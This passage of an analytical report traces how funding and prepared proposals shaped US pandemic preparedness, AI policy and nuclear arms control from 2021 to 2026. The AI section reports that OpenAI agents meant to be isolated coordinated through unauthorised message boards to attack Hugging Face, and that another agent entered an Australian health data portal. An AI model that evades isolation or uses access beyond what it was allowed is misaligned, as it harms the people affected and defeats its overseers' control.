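The group pushing most visibly for the $30 billion, Guarding Against Pandemics, was new. Gabe Bankman-Fried started it while he was a junior aide to a House member, and his brother Sam, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for most of it. In a fundraising post from autumn 2021, *Guarding Against Pandemics*, the group warned that a "political window of opportunity" would close. It had hired a lobbying firm and bought two rounds of advertising, each costing at least $100,000. InfluenceWatch's *Gabe Bankman-Fried*, a profile on a site run by a conservative research group, adds that Guarding Against Pandemics advertised in the home states of Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, another Democratic senator whose vote was in doubt.

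The group also ran a political action committee, which gives money to candidates. Sam Bankman-Fried could not simply fund more of this work himself, because the law let each person donate no more than $5,000 a year to the committee. It needed many donors, and a group cannot easily recruit thousands of supporters in the few months that a policy window may last.

The Bankman-Frieds preferred to campaign quietly. Lee Harris reported in *The American Prospect* in September 2021 that Sam Bankman-Fried wanted preparedness to become a routine budget line before it turned into a partisan fight. Some experts agreed that a sum below 1 per cent of a $3.5 trillion bill might pass unnoticed, but this also meant that few voters would notice if Congress removed it.

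After the $30 billion campaign failed, the group contributed $12 million to a proposed California ballot initiative on pandemic prevention, and Moskovitz's philanthropy added $9.5 million. The brothers also tried to elect a few candidates who would prioritize the issue. In 2022 the group had 26 lobbyists and spent over $1 million lobbying Congress, according to InfluenceWatch. In the *Washington Post* investigation *Before FTX collapse, founder poured millions into pandemic prevention*, Diamond counted at least $70 million that the brothers and their network had put into preventing pandemics since October 2021.

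This was a lot of money for a small field, and much of it came late. The commission had published its plan nine months before the *Post*'s count begins, and the White House had already halved its request for the reconciliation bill. Some of the spending may have helped later policy work, but it could not affect decisions politicians had already made.

In November 2022, FTX collapsed. Independent Institute, a think tank hostile to the aims of Guarding Against Pandemics, named the group among the organisations hit hardest. After the collapse, ProPublica (2022), the investigative news organisation, promised to return the $1.6 million it had received from a three-year, $5 million grant and gave up the rest. The grant was for work that included reporting on pandemic preparedness. Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development* reports that one charity was looking for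 other donors to replace multiyear support it had expected from the FTX Future Fund. AI policy groups also lost money they had expected.

The effects of the collapse probably came after the 2022 act, when the field needed people to defend the new programmes and ask for the money that the act had left out. The collapse cannot explain why Congress refused the $30 billion in 2021. A donor's promise to fund the work for years is an unreliable reserve if the donor's fortune can disappear in a week.

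### The WHO agreement and the cuts since 2025

Negotiations between countries took longer, and 124 countries approved the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement in 2025. Think Global Health says it contains meaningful commitments on sharing data, emergency funding and fair access. The agreement left the terms for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens, and the resulting benefits such as vaccines, to a separate annex. The opportunity to agree on a text therefore lasted beyond 2021, when Davidmanheim's comment might suggest it had closed. Money was again the weak point, as the WHO faced a $2.5 billion shortfall while preparing to put the agreement into practice. The United States had withdrawn its funding, which once made up a fifth of the organisation's resources.

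In the United States, the Trump administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2026 would have cut $18 billion from the NIH, $3.6 billion from the CDC, about $361 million from the agency that develops medical countermeasures, and $215 million from the national stockpile. These were requests, and Congress decides how much agencies receive. The proposal also kept $50 million for the CDC's outbreak forecasting centre, which the Biden administration had set up during the pandemic, and added $30 million for modernising disease surveillance. The forecasting centre is a modest example of the lasting institutions that Downs expected.

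80,000 Hours puts total US biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026, up $10 billion from its 2019 estimate, without adjusting for inflation. The increase matches the yearly cost of the Apollo Program that the commission had proposed. But the estimate covers biodefence in general, and there is little sign that the increase paid for that program.

The pandemic also helped proposals to restrict laboratory research, because suspicion that COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident made high-risk experiments on pathogens a political issue. In May 2025 an executive order paused certain experiments of this kind in the United States, ended federal funding for such work abroad and tightened oversight of high-containment laboratories. If the biosecurity field had prepared only to argue about vaccine budgets, it would have had little to contribute to the debate over this research.

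### Why did the money not come?

Competition from other priorities is the explanation with the best evidence. Manchin objected to the size of the reconciliation bill, so Democrats had to choose between programmes that most of them supported. According to Harris, Bernie Sanders, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee and had backed pandemic spending since 2005, was trying to protect dental, hearing and vision benefits for older people. The pensioners' lobby would object if Democrats dropped those benefits. Twenty Democrats signed a letter supporting the full $30 billion for pandemics, but Sanders did not, and no similar group of voters was pushing for the money. Politicians also find it hard to claim credit for preventing a pandemic.

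Fatigue with spending became more important over time. Another commenter in Peter's thread, Sanjay, had heard from people closer to the US government that officials were painfully aware of how much they had already spent, had other work waiting, and saw little appeal in an expensive new programme. Republicans made a similar argument in 2022, saying that earlier pandemic laws had already provided billions. According to a January 2025 opinion article in TIME, public attention and bipartisan support had faded along with memories of the pandemic.

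Partisanship is only a partial explanation. The 2021 request failed in a bill that needed only Democratic votes, and the 2022 act had a sponsor from each party. Sanjay did not remember hearing that polarisation was an important cause. But the parties did divide over money. All the cosponsors of Murray's separate bill to spend $4.5 billion a year on public health infrastructure were Democrats. If some Republicans had supported the spending, advocates would not have depended on Manchin.

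The claim that experts were too busy is plausible for the global bodies and for 2020, but it is a much weaker explanation of what happened in Washington after January 2021. At least one costed proposal was available by then, and by September the White House had published its own, with deadlines of 100 days to design and test a vaccine and 130 days to produce enough for the whole US population. Politicians could have funded a plan but chose to fund other things.

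### Telling a lack of capacity from a lack of will

In Washington, cheap biosecurity measures passed and expensive ones failed, which suggests that the field was held back by a lack of political will, or at least of will to spend, rather than a lack of capacity to draft proposals. If the field had lacked that capacity, officials would probably have asked for ideas and received nothing usable. Cheap and expensive measures would also probably have failed at similar rates, since the same small group of experts had to write both.

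Policy capacity is not fully separate from political will, because it includes the ability to create that will. A field with a large membership in West Virginia might have changed Manchin's mind. The advertising in his state and Sinema's cannot show whether such pressure works, because the group targeted only two senators and chose them because their votes were in doubt. A better test would be to run campaigns in randomly chosen congressional districts, then compare what members from those districts and other districts sponsored and asked party leaders to protect. Interviews with the negotiators could also establish whether anyone fought for the pandemic money before it was cut.

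The most useful evidence would show whether anyone proposed a fund for preventing future pandemics in the relief bills of 2020 and early 2021. Researchers could search committee records and lobbying disclosures, and ask former aides. If advocates asked for a fund and Congress refused, more analysts would probably not have helped, and the field would have done better to spend its money before 2020 on building public support. If nobody asked, a few people kept free of emergency work in 2020 might have done more good than the $70 million that arrived later.

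## What happened to AI policy work when political attention came in 2023, fell away and returned?

AI policy is a better test of early spending than COVID-19, because one funder had paid for experts years before most politicians took an interest. Political attention rose in 2023, fell in 2025 and returned in 2026. By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on AI. Several states had passed their own laws, including two of the most important in 2025, when the federal government was hostile to such laws.

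### The people in place before ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI one of the most discussed subjects in Congress. By then Open Philanthropy had been funding AI policy work in Washington for almost four years. Its $55 million grant allowed Georgetown University to open the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in early 2019. Georgetown announced the centre under the title *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

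In 2021 Open Philanthropy added $42 million to CSET's funding, bringing the total to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Its director, Dewey Murdick, said the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without committing to short-term projects. This freedom is most useful in quiet years, when few legislators ask for reports on AI.

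Former staff of the centre also went to work for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Jason Matheny, its founding director, oversaw policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND, a large think tank that advises the US government.

A second, much smaller investment was in the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy effectively created it in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find posts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, the placements last one or two years, and a 1970 law lets a non-profit pay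 the salaries. Open Philanthropy was already describing the fellowship to candidates in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

By October 2023, more than a dozen AI fellows were at work. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, had chosen three senators to help him write AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. At least two fellows attended the closed September meeting where senators questioned the heads of technology companies.

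The number of placements overstates how many people were working on AI laws. One of the three senators, Todd Young, said through a spokesperson that his fellow had little to do with AI policy and mostly worked on biotechnology. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee spent most of their time on a law about semiconductors and science funding, though the committee later hired them full-time. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or choose the offices fellows joined. Still, Open Philanthropy had helped put technically trained people in important offices just before those offices needed them, with about 3 per cent of the money CSET had received.

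### What came of the attention in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety organised another letter, signed by leading figures at the AI companies, warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". The center had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy late in 2022, so it already had money when journalists and politicians became interested.

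On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

The best-documented draft from this period proposed licensing. On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked in the Biden White House, emailed a detailed plan to require companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties. RAND confirmed the email but said the plan was not final. That month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. By October Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had published a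 legislative framework that included licensing.

The senators seem to have taken up a prepared proposal when a policy window opened, but they could have got the idea elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to license AI companies, and his call was far better known than an unpublished RAND memo. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its Horizon fellow was working on the plan. A researcher could check whether Alstott's draft and the senators' framework share details that Altman never proposed. Congress did not pass a licensing law.

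The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports a more direct claim about the executive order. In October 2023, it says, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. He had an obvious reason to credit his own staff, and "informed" could describe a minor contribution or a major one. But the claim is plausible, since Matheny and Alstott had both worked in that White House.

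Biden would probably have signed some order on AI even without the early investments. His administration had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022, before ChatGPT, and public pressure to act was strong. The investments are more likely to have affected how much of the order dealt with catastrophic risks. That would still be a good return on the money, because an order on discrimination and privacy alone would have done little about those risks.

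### The groups that formed afterwards

Other organisations started only once the window was open. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described three of them ten days before Biden signed the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation was still advertising for staff, and its co-founder, the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, said he was paying for everything himself. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had begun publishing research in late September. The AI Policy Institute had launched in August with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

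The AI Policy Institute shows how quickly a new group can get attention. Within about two months, Axios and Vox had reported its polls and research, and it said it had met two dozen lawmakers. Formal lobbying took longer. In October the group was still planning to start, and even the Center for AI Safety, which had $5.2 million, had only recently registered its first federal lobbyist, months after its famous letter.

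None of the three had much time to influence the executive order, which officials must have been drafting for weeks or months before Biden signed it. They may have done more to prepare for the next window. One of them, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, could start within a year of ChatGPT's release partly because its funder, the think tank Rethink Priorities, had already raised the money. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million for work on AI governance in 2022.

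### Was money short?

FTX collapsed in November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's release. According to a New York Times report summarised in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations connected with AI. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, an AI company, so the total greatly overstates what policy groups lost. The other organisations shared roughly $30 million. FTX's charitable Future Fund had also earmarked $30 million for AI safety, much of it presumably the same money. The loss was still serious for small non-profits, some of which feared they would have to return grants they had already received.

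The best figures on the shortage in 2023 come from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, many of them for AI safety, to reduce catastrophic risks. The fund had grown quickly, from 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020 to 263 worth about $9.1 million from March 2022 to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*.

In August 2023 the fund estimated that it could spend $1 million a month on projects above its usual standard. According to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), individual donors were expected to give about $120,000 a month, and Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1, bringing the total to $360,000. The fund would therefore have to turn down about $640,000 of good projects each month, or $3.84 million over six months. Donations had fallen along with technology shares and cryptocurrencies. Open Philanthropy had also just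 replaced its fixed grant with the matching offer to make the fund more independent.

A public appeal closed some of the gap. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, which would let it spend about $550,000 a month. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding constrained right now* (2023) reports a fund manager's view that money was no longer very short for the next six months, though the fund could still use more. By 21 December donors had used up all $3.5 million of Open Philanthropy's matching offer.

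The appeal ran from August to December, and Biden's order and the Bletchley summit both fell within those months. A reserve of $4 million would have covered the expected shortfall and spared the fund's managers some fundraising. It probably would not have changed the order, since the fund mostly backs individuals and small projects, many of them in technical research. The wider field still had money. Matsakis reports that Open Philanthropy had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI systems. Open Philanthropy could have covered the gap, but it expected that the matching money would otherwise go to its own grants. Finding people to assess grants was also a problem.

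Other foundations increased their AI grants during 2023. But *Foundations seek to advance AI for good* (Dervishi) reports that much of this money was for "technology for good" and AI ethics. A surge in AI giving can therefore do little for work on catastrophic risks.

### The quiet period in Washington

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had lasted less than fifteen months. In February the successor to the Bletchley meeting, renamed the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris. Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

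In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, suggests that political attention fell because new governments took office, other priorities became more urgent and the sense of competition over AI grew. The field's proposals did not cause any of these changes, so better drafting in 2023 would probably not have prevented the fall. A statute might have reduced the damage, since a president cannot repeal one alone. Whittlestone urged the field to keep arguing for safety, to look for measures that also served governments' other goals, and to write blueprints for regulation that could not yet pass. She thought a startling new capability or a conspicuous failure might revive interest.

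Some of the institutions governments had built survived. Britain renamed but kept the AI Safety Institute it had announced around the time of the Bletchley summit. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and assigned it to write evaluation guidelines for federal agencies. This fits Downs's view that institutions outlast the attention that created them, and suggests that an agency with staff is harder to undo than an executive order.

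States also passed AI laws. California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024 but signed a narrower one in September 2025. New York's governor signed a similar law, written by state legislator Alex Bores, that December. Punctuated equilibrium theory would predict something like this, because advocates who had lost access to the White House could take their proposals to friendlier state governments.

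The technology industry responded by asking Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. The House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

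A law can also be weakened after it passes, as happened in Colorado. The state adopted a sweeping AI act in 2024. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". If the field had let its staff go after 2023, it would have missed the chance to help pass the state laws and then defend them.

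### How attention returned in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and restricted access to it. In July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but coordinated through unauthorised message boards. Another OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Australia's public health system. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) credits the Hugging Face attack with starting a worldwide debate about oversight.

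The attack fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than COVID-19 does, because it was sudden and harmed a particular company. It also let advocates argue that stricter rules would have reduced the harm.

On 4 June, before the attack, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two introduced it in the House as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require developers of the largest models to report incidents, assess safety continually and submit to independent audits. The commerce secretary could order a company to suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covers models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, a threshold also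 used for the reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order, since revoked.

Many more proposals followed. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill to require shutdown mechanisms, two to make companies liable for hacking by their AI agents, and one to ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced development until a new federal safety agency exists. The list begins with bills on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, because voters dislike their use of electricity and water. Those bills will compete with safety bills for committee time, but safety measures might also pass as amendments to them.

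The executive branch acted too, mostly by asking companies to cooperate. A 2026 executive order created a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. If a model crosses the threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to selected partners. Participation is voluntary, as is the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September.

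### The midterm elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. By Gage's count in *The AI Factions* (2026), the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

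Advocates of regulation had far more money than in 2023. Public First, a political group that Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei helped to fund, said it spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter rules. Leading the Future, which wanted light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports both totals. Gage's figures, which rely on official filings, are lower, at $44.4 million for groups seeking stricter rules and $27.9 million for their opponents. They cover only independent expenditures, such as advertisements a group buys without coordinating with a candidate, and that may explain much of the difference.

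Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won, against 41 of Leading the Future's 48. These results are a poor measure of which group spent better, because Leading the Future supported many people in safe seats. Their most direct contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, where Public First spent $15 million to help Bores, the author of New York's law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost, but the fight led OpenAI employees to object so strongly that the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

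The new majority doesn't guarantee a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree even if every Democrat did, and Trump could veto the bill. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a stronger FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. It would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build better AI with little human help. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan may proceed without him, which would give advocates a better bill but might lose the Republican votes it needs.

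The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which has more than two dozen members from both parties, may be more useful in the next emergency. When an AI system fails or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to work out what happened and advise Congress. If this works, outside experts will know where to send advice in the first few days.

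### 2023 and 2026 compared

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than a dozen Horizon AI fellows; CSET with over 50 staff two years earlier | Over 100 Horizon fellows and alumni; about 500 people in AI safety governance worldwide |
| Money | Long-Term Future Fund expects to fall $3.84 million short over six months | Public First reports spending over $63 million on the elections |
| Proposals | RAND's licensing draft; the Blumenthal–Hawley framework | FRONTIER Act and many other federal bills |
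| Binding federal rules | Executive order, revoked in January 2025 | No comprehensive statute by 2 December; the new testing scheme is voluntary |
| State laws | No broad law on catastrophic AI risks | Laws in California and New York; Colorado's earlier act weakened |

The Horizon total comes from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) and includes people who have finished their fellowships and may have left government. The worldwide figure of 500 staff comes from *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of a French AI safety think tank. The essay also estimates that the US field has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Its author openly has an interest in more money for advocacy, but the ratio is consistent with Open Philanthropy's early spending, which was many times higher for CSET's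 research than for Horizon's first fellows.

More than 3,700 people applied to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 fellowship in AI policy, over seven times the estimated number working in the whole field. That figure is a poor guide to how many experienced people a funder could hire during a policy window. An applicant may be a student or an engineer who has never drafted a bill, and Horizon's 2027 call encourages current students and recent graduates to apply. The essay says that the field has no route into lobbying comparable to these fellowships, and few jobs for people who would carry out the work. It also notes that the Center for AI Policy, one of the few advocacy groups in Washington, failed to get funding.

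More money also does not mean more of every kind of work. Public First spent almost a hundred times the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 monthly shortfall, but it spent the money on elections rather than on work such as explaining to committee aides how an audit should work. Advocates who want rules that Anthropic opposes also can't count on this money, because the company supplied part of it.

The clearest improvement was in the drafts legislators had to work with. They went from frameworks and an unfinished memo in 2023 to bills with definitions, thresholds and enforcement powers before the 2026 election, and some of the state laws had been tried in practice. But the binding results in Washington were no better by December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states still acting without a comprehensive federal law, and a Utah Republican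 planning to reintroduce a safety bill he had withdrawn earlier in the year.

### What would have happened without the advocates?

AI companies, not advocates, set off both bursts of attention. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT led to the first, and alarming events produced by companies' own systems led to the second in 2026. In 2023 Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write Biden's *Blueprint*, described a feeling that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". Congress did lose interest, but another chance came less than three years later. Advocates who had spent everything in 2023 for that reason would have regretted having nothing left.

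Advocates may have made politicians quicker to see the events of 2026 as a safety problem. The head of the French think tank counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed the loss of control over AI, or AI as capable as people across most tasks, up from a handful in early 2023. According to the essay, the number doubles about every five and a half months, but that rate cannot have held for the whole period because it would have turned a handful into more than the entire Congress. Most of the growth must be recent, which makes it harder to separate the effect of years of meetings from that of the new models.

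The elections are weak evidence of advocates' influence. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, links the Democrats' victories to anger over data centres, which has more to do with local costs than with catastrophic risks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, report that a strong national swing carried Democrats to victory even in Texas and South Carolina, and that both big AI political groups largely stayed out of the general election. Most of the winning Democrats Public First backed would probably have beaten their Republican opponents without its support. Its money is more likely to have mattered in primaries, where it could affect which Democrat became the candidate.

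Unrelated news helped chip export proposals that were already written. Some policy groups had been pushing since at least 2023 for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and several bills were waiting in Congress. Then, in late October 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Within weeks, as Lau and colleagues describe, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Advocates could not have planned the scandal, but without the earlier bills, legislators would have had only a few weeks to write detailed export rules before the year-end vote.

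The state laws are the strongest evidence that particular people made a difference. In California, Wiener kept working on AI legislation after the governor's veto and came back with a narrower bill while the White House wanted less regulation. Another legislator might eventually have done the same, but there was no surge in national attention to prompt one in 2025. In November Wiener won a seat in the US House with Public First's support. San Francisco would have elected a Democrat anyway, but probably not one who had already written a state AI safety law and had a federal version to propose.

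## Was the expiry of New START a policy window, and who was placed to use it?

In February 2021, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START for five years, using the only extension the treaty allowed. Arms control groups therefore knew five years ahead that its limits would end on 5 February 2026. Biosecurity and AI groups never had such advance notice of when their issues would get attention. By that date, nuclear groups had published proposals, the press had covered the issue widely, and Russia had offered to keep the limits for another year, but the limits still lapsed.

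### What ended in February 2026

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counting each warhead on a deployed long-range missile and one for each heavy bomber. Each country could deploy up to 700 missiles and bombers. It could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use, which prevented either country from keeping a large reserve it could deploy quickly. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) describes the treaty as the first to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly. Liang and Kimball work for the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group that Kimball directs. The treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and China was not a party to it.

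By 2026 neither government had inspected the other's nuclear forces under the treaty for almost six years. They paused inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data on its forces. Putin said Russia would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if Britain and France joined arms control talks, though he later promised to keep to the limits. The US State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024 but found no large breach. The limits were the only part of the treaty left to save, and each government checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and intelligence.

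On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but Washington had still not formally replied on 4 February (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed keeping the limits informally for six months while arms control talks resumed. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed this, but no US official did. On the day the treaty expired, Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Russia's foreign minister then said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

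In December Kimball wrote, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), that Trump had "turned down" Putin's offer. Liang's account is more precise, describing silence rather than a refusal. If nobody in the White House made a formal decision, advocates had no particular meeting or memo to influence.

The United States and Russia had faced this kind of deadline twice before, with better results.

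| Deadline | Position beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009, end of the 1991 START treaty | Negotiations on a successor well under way | New START signed four months later |
| February 2021, original end of New START | One extension available, and a new US president in favour | Extension agreed two days before the deadline |
| February 2026, end of the extension | No extension left and no formal talks | Limits lapsed |

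In 2020 the first Trump administration resisted a simple extension while it tried to bring China into the talks. The treaty survived because American voters replaced the president three months before the deadline. A deadline can make governments choose, but the choice depends on who is in office and on whether negotiators started work long before. The 2026 expiry was also foreseeable. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, gave the exact date almost four years ahead and saw no prospect of a follow-on treaty.

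### From the expiry to Shenzhen

Another scheduled event came soon afterwards. The 191 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits nuclear-armed members to pursue disarmament, were due to review it in New York from April. Countries without nuclear weapons use these conferences to press the countries that have them. The previous two had ended without an agreed final document, according to *Global nuclear arms control under pressure in 2026* (Zamora, 2025). The 2026 conference did not get the largest nuclear powers to negotiate limits. Kimball wrote in December that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China in any format.

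The nearest thing to a diplomatic opening came on 19 November, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The statement named no steps towards limiting arsenals. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it gave no timetable and that Putin acknowledged it set no ambitious goals and bound nobody.

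The three leaders also declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on those words in 1985, and the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises repeated them in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The same five have held regular nuclear discussions since 2010, but Kimball says these have produced no tangible results on disarmament.

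Xi's published statement in Shenzhen left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control. China's disarmament ambassador had repeated that condition the day after New START expired. The omission may reflect a change of policy or only a host's courtesy. Trump's comments suggest that China still holds to the condition in private, since he told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up. Feng, in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*, argues that Beijing uses the promise of talks, and the threat to leave them, to win concessions on other subjects.

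### Who was left to use the date

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, for decades one of the nuclear field's largest private funders, decided to leave it in 2021, the same year Biden and Putin fixed New START's expiry date. In 2015 the foundation had set a goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. In MacArthur Foundation's *Hard choices and inspiring creativity*, staff explain that they saw no "line of sight" to achieving their goals in time. The foundation made about $30 million in final grants and closed the programme in 2024, so its support ended shortly before the treaty's well-publicised expiry. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asks why the board, having judged one goal unreachable, did not choose another in the same field.

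Estimates of how much funding the field lost differ. Toma, who had worked at a network of peace and security donors, used the network's data to estimate that private philanthropy gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues. About $15 million of that, roughly a third, came from MacArthur. MacArthur reportedly put its own share higher, at around 45 per cent of philanthropic funding for non-profits working on nuclear issues. The two figures may cover different years or different kinds of group. On either estimate, the decision by MacArthur's board removed more money than the field could easily replace.

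The net loss looked smaller, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had announced that it expected to give around $10 million a year. Toma therefore expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year after 2023, yet she also predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Both forecasts could be right only if the new money was a poor substitute for the old, and Toma thought it might be, because MacArthur made large, flexible grants over several years and supported some organisations that had few other big funders. In 2021 the Arms Control Association itself had 11.5 full-time staff and a budget of $1.6 million, a quarter of which came from MacArthur.

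MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews with 68 people, including grantees, other funders and nuclear experts. MacArthur had given $12.8 million of its final grants to ten organisations that it considered the field's foundations. Nearly half of them found some replacement money, but most still worried about continuing their usual work. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. A count of staff before and after would be better evidence than these impressions, but losing newcomers would be a serious problem for a field whose leaders have been in place for decades.

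The US government also lost capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points to funding cuts at the State Department, the nonproliferation office of the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It gives no figures but concludes that the United States would have less capacity to carry out a follow-on agreement even if one were politically possible. Non-profits cannot make up for the loss because they have no access to classified intelligence and no authority to negotiate.

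### The money that arrived

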